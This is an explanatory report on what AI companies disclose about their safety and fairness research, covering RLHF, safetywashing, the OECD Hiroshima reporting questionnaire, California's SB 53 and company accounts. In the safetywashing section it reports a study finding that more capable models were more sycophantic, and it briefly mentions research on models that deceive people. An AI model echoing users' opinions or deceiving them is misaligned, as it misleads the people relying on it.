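# What AI companies disclose about their safety and fairness research

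## What counts as safety research, and what companies can disclose about it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also research how to keep those systems from causing harm. Safety research aims to prevent harm through misuse, accident or misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Fairness research studies bias and unequal treatment by AI systems. Companies tell the public about this work in their accounts, pledges and papers, at conferences, and in answers to questionnaires, such as the one the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Much of this information is self-reported, which means that it comes from the company itself and no outsider has checked it.

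Outsiders read these disclosures to learn how much a company invests in making its AI safe and fair. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the market as a whole, because it does not collect the full value of the safety it creates. The result is theoretical, but it gives outsiders a reason not to assume that commercial pressure will lead companies to invest enough. Actual investment is hard to measure from outside because the company holds the budgets, staff lists and computing records.

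### Inputs, outputs and results

Suppose a company wants to know why its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice. The inputs are the staff, money and computing power it assigns to the problem. The outputs are what the researchers produce, such as a paper, a testing tool or a talk. If the work succeeds and the company applies it, the result is that fewer people come to harm, which is what the public cares about.

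Companies disclose much more about some of these steps than others. Only the company can supply figures for inputs, so outsiders mostly have to trust them, and even an accurate figure does not show what the money bought. Outputs are easier to judge because anyone can read a paper or run a tool. But the company decides what to release, so a list of its papers may leave out much of its research.

Results are the hardest to show. Harm might fall because the research worked, because people used the product differently, or because nobody reported the incidents. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports of AI incidents are rising while the developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. There are no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness over time. According to the same survey, gains on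 one dimension can come at the expense of another, so better privacy may mean worse fairness. Better data would help only a little with catastrophes, because a year without one could be the result of good research or of luck.

### Where safety research begins and ends

Even an honest input figure depends on what the company counts as safety research. Some work concerns extreme risks, such as people losing control of a powerful system or using one to make biological weapons. Product safety work tries to stop a system already on sale from abusing users or helping with fraud. Fairness research might test whether a model that helps decide on loans treats applicants differently by age, race or gender. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety in its *AI Safety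 Index* (2026).

Researchers define safety research in different ways. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked at research that helps developers build systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". They left out work on reducing the risks of systems already in use, and fairness is not one of their eleven research categories. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a similarly narrow definition of safety and put discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions under AI ethics.

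Silva describes the scope of safety as a choice and objects to its consequences. Many developers publish frameworks that specify which dangerous model abilities require the company to act. Most of these frameworks do not require action over racial or other discrimination, however widespread, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory harm. Silva says the field treats harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to others as mere bias. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also argue for a wider definition, on historical grounds. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are an ordinary engineering concern rather than a matter of human extinction.

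If a company defines safety research widely enough to include every improvement in reliability, it can report a large safety effort while doing only what it would have done for its customers anyway.

### Human feedback, a dual-purpose case

Dual-purpose research makes a system safer and also more capable or easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to predict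 which answer a person would prefer, and they adjusted GPT-3 until its answers scored well with that model. They named the result InstructGPT.

Some of the gains were plainly about safety. On tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from that text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect. But InstructGPT was not significantly fairer than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size when the prompt asked for maximum bias.

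The commercial gains were larger. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, investing more in aligning existing models was better value than training bigger ones.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic, a rival developer, discusses whether work on human feedback was safety research. It sorts its own projects into capabilities, which make models better at any task; "alignment capabilities", new methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which checks whether those methods work. It places human feedback in the second group. Anthropic acknowledges that safety researchers often debate whether this work "really" was safety research, but says it was, because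 later safety techniques build on it and better-behaved models can help with alignment research. Anthropic adds that evidence of commercial value may persuade other developers to invest in safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives grounds for doubting that some supposed safety tests measure safety separately from general ability. The researchers combined dozens of models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score per model, then measured how closely safety test scores correlated with it. For two popular tests of how well chatbots satisfy human preferences, the correlations were 78.7% and 62.1%; the researchers regard anything under 40% as low. The correlation was 81.2% for a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test that Ouyang and colleagues had used as evidence of InstructGPT's truthfulness. A developer could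 therefore raise such scores simply by training a more capable model.

This evidence casts more doubt on the tests than on the technique. Contractors preferred a model trained with human feedback to GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, so the feedback gave users something that size alone had not. But the improvement was mostly in what customers pay for.

The three main bias tests that Ren and colleagues examined were less closely tied to capability by the same measure. Their correlations ranged from −37.3% to 33.2%, which suggests that capability alone does not drive the results. Ren and colleagues' proposed definition, which is based on whether the work is separable from capability, therefore comes close to including fairness and excluding human feedback. Delaney and colleagues' definition, which is based on the scale of the risk, includes human feedback and excludes fairness.

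An invented example shows how a company's figures depend on what counts as safety research. Companies A and B each spend $100 million a year on research. Company A spends $4 million on extreme risks, $8 million on human feedback and $2 million on fairness. Company B spends $7 million on extreme risks and $1 million on each of the other two.

| What counts as safety research | Company A | Company B |
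|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks only | 4% | 7% |
| Extreme risks and human feedback | 12% | 8% |
| Extreme risks, human feedback and fairness | 14% | 9% |

Company B looks more committed on the first row and Company A on the other two, although each company's work is the same in every row. Splitting the cost of human feedback evenly between safety and product development would put them at 8% and 7.5%, but nothing in the research itself requires an even split. The classification of human feedback also matters for real companies. Of the 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that Delaney and colleagues collected, 31 concerned human feedback. Excluding all 31 would go too far, because they include methods for supervising future systems, and those methods are still too immature to help current products.

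How large a safety project looks also depends on which input is measured. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), while the original GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Measured in computing power, a project that transformed the product would have looked less than 2 percent as large as GPT-3's original training.

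### Disclosure as a signal

Outsiders cannot observe a company's intentions, so they look for actions that an indifferent company would be unlikely to take. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies to AI the idea of a costly signal, which is a statement or action that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it fails to follow through. A company that publicly promises to test its models is "tying its hands", because critics can quote the promise back to it. Money spent on a testing facility is a sunk cost. Installment costs fall due later, as when a company accepts continuing checks on how it uses its AI chips. A company bears reducible costs up front but can recover them over time; CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

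A published paper has several of the qualities of a good signal. It takes researchers' time, other scientists can test its claims, and critics can cite it if the company later ignores the findings. A spending figure is a weaker signal because a company can state one with almost no effort, whether or not it spent the money, and readers cannot check it against the company's records. The figure is somewhat more useful if the company also says what it counts as safety research, because readers can then compare it with later figures on the same basis to see whether the effort has shrunk.

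Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, judges a signal by how easily a company could send it without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A declaration of ethical principles fails that test unless ethical conduct reliably goes with it. Signals that are easy to send require little change in behaviour, but competition may prevent companies from sending more demanding ones. Signals can also become less reliable once outsiders reward them. If companies are rewarded for safety papers, they have a reason to produce more papers and to label more of their work as safety.

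Dual-purpose research is also a poor signal of a company's commitment to safety. If a company would pay for human feedback anyway because customers like the result, its spending shows little about what it would give up for safety. Anthropic may be right that human feedback was safety research, but spending on it may still be weak evidence of commitment.

### Safetywashing

The opposing worry is safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety research when it does little to reduce risk, or mainly improves capability or reputation. Ren and colleagues use the word for techniques that pass as safety research but improve safety no more than they improve a model's other properties. One of their examples is a question-answering test whose creators built it to contrast with a test of bias. Scores on it correlate closely with capability (76.8%), yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric.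 Ren and colleagues note that people can exploit the confusion over what safety means "intentionally or not", so safetywashing does not require bad faith.

The researchers propose that makers of safety tests publish each test's correlation with capability, so that readers can tell whether a better score reflects more than a bigger model. This would help, though a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. A property can also matter even if it correlates strongly with capability. For example, a more capable model may really be less prone to some accidents, even if safety research didn't cause the improvement. Test results are most informative when the property being measured tends to get worse as capability increases. In the study, more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often repeated the user's own opinion back, so a developer that reports less sycophancy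 in a stronger model has probably done something deliberate to reduce it.

### Who reads the disclosures

Regulators read these disclosures to see whether companies are managing risks, and investors read them to judge a company's exposure to those risks. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to help a developer attract customers and job applicants. They also note that governments and charities need to know what companies are researching, or they may fund research that duplicates it. Companies learn from one another's reports too. The OECD (2025) found that leading developers increasingly see sharing information about risk management as a way to build trust and make investment more predictable. Outside raters also depend on this material. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers based their grades largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures,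 according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Competitors also read what companies disclose, which gives companies a serious reason to stay silent. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders repair the software, but it also revealed to rivals how far Anthropic had got, and OpenAI's chief executive called it "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma. A laboratory with proof of a danger can warn the public, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, when rivals are likely to react, advanced laboratories withhold their findings more often than others do because they have a more valuable lead to lose. Ding's model concerns warnings about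 specific dangers, but if the same holds for safety research more generally, readers who assume that silent companies are inactive will be most mistaken about the companies that are furthest ahead.

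## Reporting questionnaires and legal duties

Since 2023, governments have asked AI companies to research the risks of their products and to report on how they manage those risks. Governments first sought voluntary pledges, then used a standard questionnaire, and have now passed some laws. In response, companies have so far disclosed much more about their procedures than about their research.

### The promises of 2023

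In July 2023 several AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, and 16 companies had eventually signed. The seventh commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", including research on bias, discrimination and privacy. Under the same heading, companies "commit generally" to supporting their trust and safety teams and advancing AI safety research. The first commitment, which is mainly about testing, also covers research on interpretability (how a system reaches its decisions) and on making systems harder to misuse.

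The commitment to prioritise safety research set no baseline, amount or deadline for judging whether a company had kept it. Prioritising something means putting it ahead of other things, so an outsider would also need to know what else the company was doing. Suppose a company doubles its safety research from $10 million to $20 million a year while its total research spending grows from $200 million to $1 billion. Safety's share of the total falls from 5% to 2%, so the company and its critics could disagree about whether it had prioritised safety.

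The companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering the safety tests they had carried out, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They also promised to disclose their safety procedures. They made no similar promise to report on their research. A company can test a model for bias and publish the score without doing any research on how to reduce bias.

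More companies joined in September 2023. The text for this second group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the research commitment word for word. The main change was to the promises about particular models. In July these covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, but for the second group they covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

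In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a similar but longer list of 11 voluntary actions, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The eighth is to "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks" and to prioritise investment in measures that reduce them. The G7's examples of research topics include protecting children, respecting human rights and avoiding harmful bias. The first action also lists fairness among the subjects on which organisations should "endeavor" to advance research and investment.

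The G7 used weaker language in its code for sharing research than for doing it. Organisations "commit" to conducting, collaborating on or investing in research, but they are only "encouraged to share research and best practices on risk mitigation". A company could therefore follow the code closely without publishing any of its findings. The G7 also wanted companies to share information about risks with one another and the public, but said that this reporting should safeguard intellectual property.

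### How the Hiroshima questionnaire works

The G7 had promised to find ways to monitor whether organisations follow the code, and it asked the OECD to develop one. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in a pilot in 2024, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The OECD opened the final version, the Hiroshima reporting framework, in February 2025.

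Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI systems may take part in the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework if it is based in an eligible country. A country qualifies if it belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an assessment for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Early participants included Microsoft, several Japanese telecoms companies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

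An organisation fills in an online form, which takes about three to four hours according to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*. The organisation should leave out anything confidential or proprietary. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires it to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They don't check whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the whole report under the organisation's name.

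The main penalty is removal from the OECD's list of participants, which may happen if an organisation stops reporting, knowingly gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. But because OECD staff do not verify the answers, somebody else would usually have to discover the problem, which is difficult when a claim concerns research inside a company. To check such a claim without exposing commercial secrets, the OECD can ask for supporting information that it will not publish, but it has no duty to do so.

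The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The first four sections contain 29 questions and cover identifying risks, managing them, reporting on AI systems, and governance. Section 5 covers helping people recognise AI-generated content, section 6 research and investment to advance safety and reduce social risks, and section 7 benefits to society.

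### The four questions about research

The table lists every question the OECD asked in section 6, with Anthropic's April 2025 answers from its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). All four answers refer the reader to the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website.

| Question | What the OECD asked | Where Anthropic sent the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | How the organisation advances research and investment on security, safety, bias and disinformation, fairness, explainability and interpretability, transparency, robustness or trustworthiness | Hub pages on identifying risks, assessing risks, technical standards, public reports and public benefit research |
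| 6b | How it collaborates on and invests in research on authenticating content and tracing its origin | The hub page on transparency about AI-generated content |
| 6c | Whether it takes part in projects, collaborations and research investments that support safety, security and trustworthiness, or tools for evaluating and reducing risk | The hub page on assessing and reducing risks |
| 6d | What research or investment it is pursuing to minimise socio-economic or environmental risks | Hub pages on public benefit research and economic impact research |

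The OECD did not ask for an amount of money, a share of the research budget, a number of staff or a list of papers. Three of the questions begin with "how" or "what", so a company can answer them with a description. It could answer question 6c with just "yes", although the form leaves room for more.

Fairness appears only in 6a, where it shares one answer box with about eight other subjects. A company with a large security team and nobody working on fairness could answer truthfully by describing only its security research, and a reader might not notice that fairness was missing.

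The OECD asked companies for more detail about their work for social benefit than about their research. All four questions in section 7, on subjects such as digital literacy and the United Nations' development goals, end with "Please provide examples". None of the research questions in section 6 ends this way. Even one example would give readers the name of a project they could look up.

The OECD also did not define "research" or "investment". Accounting rules define what a company may count as research and development, but in the questionnaire "investment" could mean a safety team's salaries, a grant to a university or a stake in a start-up. If the OECD had asked for a total without defining these terms, companies would have reported figures that nobody could compare.

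In section 4, the OECD came closer to asking about research outputs when it asked how organisations share research and best practices on managing risk. A list of publications would be a good answer, but so would a sentence about attending industry meetings.

### What companies answered

Anthropic's answers in section 6 contain no figures or papers, describe no research project and do not mention fairness. The OECD raised harmful bias in section 2, where Anthropic referred readers to its model report for bias test results. Those results may show how a particular model performed, but not who at Anthropic works on bias or what they are trying to find out.

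Anthropic's answers to the research questions only direct the reader elsewhere, but some of its other answers provide the information itself. In the section on governance, it explained its legal status as a public benefit corporation and described the training that all its staff receive. It also described how it tells users that they are talking to an AI system.

Anthropic publishes a great deal of safety research, so its answers are a poor guide to how much research it does. A company that signs up to several schemes can save work by keeping one account of its practices and linking to it. Bogen and colleagues accept that this is an established way to share information, but point out that links make it hard to compare companies or follow changes over time, because a company can alter the linked page. For example, most of Anthropic's answers link to the *Voluntary Commitments* part of its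 hub, which has changed since April 2025. It now describes a framework for complying with SB 53, a Californian law that had not been passed when Anthropic submitted its report.

In the first round, Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, compared with 18 for NEC's, 28 for Google's, 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to an appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Length is a very rough guide to disclosure, since a long report may be full of general statements. Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports then available and found that the developers of foundation models (large models on which others build products) followed two main patterns. Some wrote at length about their governance but relied on their own published documents and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others, including Anthropic, gave short, uniform answers that referred readers elsewhere.

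Large companies that sell software to businesses tended to give more technical detail, describing dedicated AI safety teams, automated testing and ways of evaluating the most advanced models. A dedicated team is some evidence of effort, but teams can vary greatly in size. Across the reports, Bogen and colleagues found little quantitative evidence for companies' claims. For instance, companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results.

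Several organisations gave only limited answers on research investment because they did not consider research part of their business. This is reasonable for a consultancy or a company that buys its models from someone else. A limited answer in section 6 may therefore mean that a company does no research, does a lot but describes it elsewhere, or has no reason to do any.

Microsoft made a more useful disclosure outside its Hiroshima report. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) names an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, set up to expand research on priority risks. The number of universities does not show how much work they do or what Microsoft pays for it. But naming a programme with outside partners is more useful than saying that a company "invests in safety research", because a journalist or researcher can ask those partners what the programme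 involves.

### Who has reported

Published counts of first-round reports range from 17 to 25. The OECD's list of reports shows that the counts differ mostly because they were made on different dates.

| Date | Reports published so far | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | First group, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital |
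| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys |

The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the figure of 19 for April 2025. The OECD's analysis covered 20 organisations, and Bogen and colleagues counted 24 in late November.

The figure of 17 comes from CAIDP, whose list of the first group omits two very small organisations, MGOIT and West Lake Research & Education Service. Both had published their reports by mid-March 2025, so the date does not explain the figure. The OECD's web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also wrongly describes all 25 first-round reports as part of the 2025 analysis. The last five arrived after the OECD had published that analysis.

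By the end of November 2026, organisations had published another 35 reports in a second round. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again, and Cohere reported for the first time. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI had pledged to submit reports in the new round but were not yet listed. Meta and xAI have never been listed. A missing report does not show that a company neglects safety research, but it limits what outsiders can learn about the industry from the questionnaire, because some of the companies they would most like to compare have not reported.

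### Whether readers can compare the reports

The OECD's first review of the answers, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), came out in September 2025 and drew preliminary insights from the 20 reports available. In a positive summary based on the organisations' own accounts, the OECD reported that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help researchers understand how models behave.

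Hersey (2025) commented in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the review also revealed wide variation between the reports, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. When the OECD launched the second version in May 2026, it still said that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices" (OECD, 2026).

Bogen and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Of the 24 organisations in their study, 13 described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models and ten mixed the two. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took mixed or other approaches. About a third relied heavily on links. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

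These differences make research particularly hard to compare. If one company describes all its fairness work and another describes only the bias tests for its latest model, the first will seem to do more even if the second has a larger fairness team. And if a company writes that it is "expanding" its fairness research, readers need to know whether it has hired the researchers or only decided to hire them.

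Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to write detailed answers. These companies prefer to direct readers to their own existing documents. Smaller organisations, which have fewer such documents, often answered the questions directly. A reader who judged companies by their answers alone might therefore think better of a small consultancy than of a laboratory with hundreds of researchers.

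Defenders of the loose format argue that it brings in organisations that would otherwise not take part. A questionnaire written for developers of the largest models would make little sense to a telecoms company, and a small firm might not have the staff to complete it. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), which gives the view of business groups, supports a common format that each organisation uses voluntarily and at its own discretion. Business at OECD expects this can still make it easier to compare how companies reduce risks.

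The evidence on participation is mixed. By November 2025, the first round had attracted 24 organisations of very different sizes from eight countries, which supports the argument. But 18 of them were large enterprises. Bogen and colleagues also heard that open questions could put organisations off, because deciding what to include takes time. Small firms in particular may lack the people and policy knowledge to decide. A few precise questions might suit them better than open ones.

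Commercial secrecy is a more serious reason for leaving out figures. A rival could use a breakdown of research spending to work out which problems a laboratory considers urgent or close to a solution. The OECD protects companies from this by telling them not to submit confidential information. Companies also worry about how outsiders will use the answers. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, they met objections to their proposal for ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that some companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

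The need for secrecy depends on what a company would have to reveal. A detailed budget might help competitors, but a list of the company's published papers would not, and neither would the names of public research programmes or the company's definition of safety research. Total spending on safety research, rounded to the nearest $50 million, would reveal far less than a budget for each project. The OECD could ask for this total and the other three items without requiring companies to disclose the secrets they have most reason to protect.

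### What changed in 2026

Bogen and colleagues recommended mixing structured and open questions, tailoring the questions to different kinds of organisation, and adding quantitative measurements. Four months later, on 28 May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0, which makes at least the first two changes. It separates model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is also simpler for small firms and takes account of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Respondents can select the tools and metrics they use from an OECD catalogue.

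The new version keeps the same seven sections. Some of the questions have changed, and respondents now combine tick-boxes with written answers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in its guide for prospective participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The ministry counted 57 organisations that had said they would use the new version.

In its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, the OECD asks organisations how they identify and evaluate risks. The tick-box options include internal and external research initiatives that do not depend on a particular model, system or application. This separates general research from routine product testing, so readers can now count how many companies say they do each.

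But companies that tick the same box may be doing very different amounts of research. One might have a single employee who reads about risks for part of the week, and another a department of 200. Tick-boxes also make it easy to claim a practice without describing it. Although answers in the old format were hard to compare, the new format could make companies look more alike than they are. Readers will need the written answers to see how the companies differ.

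Version 2.0 also has a little more about fairness. The OECD asks respondents to describe how they ensure data quality and fairness when they collect and select data, and suggests examples such as audits of datasets. Organisations may also mention fairness as one of their criteria when they explain how they decide to release a system. Both questions are about how a company builds and releases its products. A good answer would show that the company considers fairness, but the company might be using methods that others developed.

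Microsoft took part in the OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. According to IT Brief Australia, the company regards the lack of consistent measurement as a major gap, because nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures it differently. Bogen and colleagues also want organisations to say which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found. A figure for research spending would be much more credible if it had been checked in this way.

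### What the law requires instead

CAIDP called the first company reports a meaningful step, but argued in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give enough legal clarity to protect human rights. It urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable rules. Some binding disclosure rules now exist, but they focus on how a company handles dangerous models.

California's SB 53 applies to large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), each developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Among other things, the developer must explain in the framework how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. For instance, a developer might set a threshold at the point where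 a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar requirement. Developers that sign it agree to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The last condition requires developers to consider the next level of danger in advance.

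Neither provision requires a company to disclose how much it spends on safety research, how many people work on it or what they have published. A developer could comply with both by carefully describing its thresholds.

The voluntary policies that came before these rules had much the same focus. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found nine common elements in the safety policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. They include thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection against model theft, conditions for halting development, and plans for testing and oversight, but not research spending or publications.

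Lawmakers have a good reason to concentrate on thresholds and safeguards. If a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a company that restricts it protects the public better than one that has written many papers about the danger. A duty to report research spending could give companies more reason to relabel product work as safety research. A published framework also gives outsiders specific commitments to hold a company to, especially where the law requires the company to follow it. Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire bind a company much less, since the worst penalty for a false answer is normally removal from a list.

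The rules may also lead to more research without making it public. A company cannot set a measurable threshold for a dangerous ability until someone has worked out how to measure that ability. If good tests do not exist, the company has to develop them or pay others to do so. Readers of the company's framework will see the threshold, but they may learn little about the research behind it or how confident the researchers are in their tests.

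Legal duties do less to encourage fairness research. California's thresholds concern catastrophic risk, so a developer can set them without studying unequal treatment. A company may still choose to cover discrimination in its framework, as NVIDIA and Cohere do.

Legal duties can make voluntary disclosures more informative, because readers can see what a company does without being required to. Anthropic now keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and as a statement of what it believes best practice should be. A reader can compare the two documents to see where Anthropic promises more than the law requires. Readers cannot make the same comparison for research spending, because these rules set no minimum for it.

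The companies that signed the White House commitments intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A rule about thresholds does not cover the same issue as the promise to prioritise research on bias, privacy and other social risks, so under the pledge's wording that promise is still in effect. Each company still decides how to show that it has kept it.

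## Research spending in company accounts

A company that promised to prioritise safety research could show it had kept its word by publishing what it spent. Its accounts are an obvious place to look for the figure. A company has less freedom there than in a voluntary questionnaire, because standard-setters decide what the accounts must include and, once it sells shares to the public, investors can sue it over false statements. But the rules are meant to help investors judge a company's finances, and they do not require it to explain what its research is for.

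### What research and development includes

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting rules, defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that could lead to a new or much better product. Development turns that knowledge into a plan or design. A company must disclose its total research and development (R&D) costs, which include researchers' pay, materials, equipment, work by outside contractors and a reasonable share of indirect costs, such as the rent on a shared building. With some exceptions, including certain software costs, it must record R&D as an expense in the year it incurs the cost.

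Some safety work falls outside that total. The FASB excludes quality control during commercial production and routine changes to existing products from R&D. Studying why models deceive people would probably count as R&D, but monitoring a live chatbot for fraud probably would not, even if it prevented more harm, because it is part of running the service.

Companies can group their costs by function, such as research, sales and administration, or by type, such as wages and computing. Neither grouping shows whether research served safety or capability, because an accountant can record the costs correctly without knowing what was studied. Suppose two researchers each earn $600,000 and use $2 million of computing. One studies how to detect lying in a model, and the other studies how to make a model write better code. Their combined costs would appear as $5.2 million of R&D in accounts grouped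 by function, or as $1.2 million of wages and $4 million of computing in accounts grouped by type.

A new US rule will give readers more detail, but only about types of cost. The FASB adopted it in November 2024, and public companies must follow it in annual reports for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. A company must state how much of each main expense line went on employee pay, inventory, depreciation of equipment and amortisation of intangible assets such as patents. It can describe the remainder in words. Readers of a company's R&D line will learn what its researchers cost, which would give them a better total to compare a safety team's pay with. They may learn less about computing, since a company that rents its chips could leave the rent in the remainder.

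A separate US rule requires public companies to disclose, for each business segment, the significant expenses they regularly report to their chief decision-maker. Under this rule, a company might have to publish its spending on safety research if its chief executive regularly received that figure and the amount was large enough to matter to investors. The rule does not require a company to disclose a figure it never calculates.

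### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq. On the cover page of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company discusses safety mainly as a matter of governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic wants the trustees to include people with expertise in AI safety.

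These arrangements could protect a research budget if the directors had to choose between safety and profit, but they do not show how large the budget is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about the industry, thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible to investors and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". A prospectus may be a poor guide to that willingness, because a company selling shares has reasons to reassure buyers about its costs.

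*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a more specific warning for investors in November. The company said its models might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. The warning shows investors that the safety policy might affect the business, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic has budgeted to deal with the risk.

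News reports of the filing describe Anthropic's costs mostly by type. For the first half of 2026, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Operating expenses came to about $17 billion, which leaves roughly $1.7 billion for everything else. None of the three categories is research. Anthropic's researchers are presumably counted under personnel and their experiments under computing, along with the cost of serving customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, notes that the computing figure includes spending beyond serving customers, so readers cannot use it to work out the cost of serving them either.

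Neither Franzen nor EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a figure for R&D or for safety research. Anthropic may still have reported one, since journalists leave out most of a document this long and companies often put such totals in the notes. The possible uses EconoTimes lists for the money Anthropic raises are also types of cost: infrastructure, operating costs, and hiring or keeping staff. Any of these could include spending on safety research or on making a chatbot faster.

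### When costs change but the research does not

Even if Anthropic published its spending on safety research, readers would need to know why the figure had changed. In the third quarter of 2026 the company bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable computing under its long-term deals. A safety team that ran some of its experiments on the short-term computing would spend more for the same amount of research.

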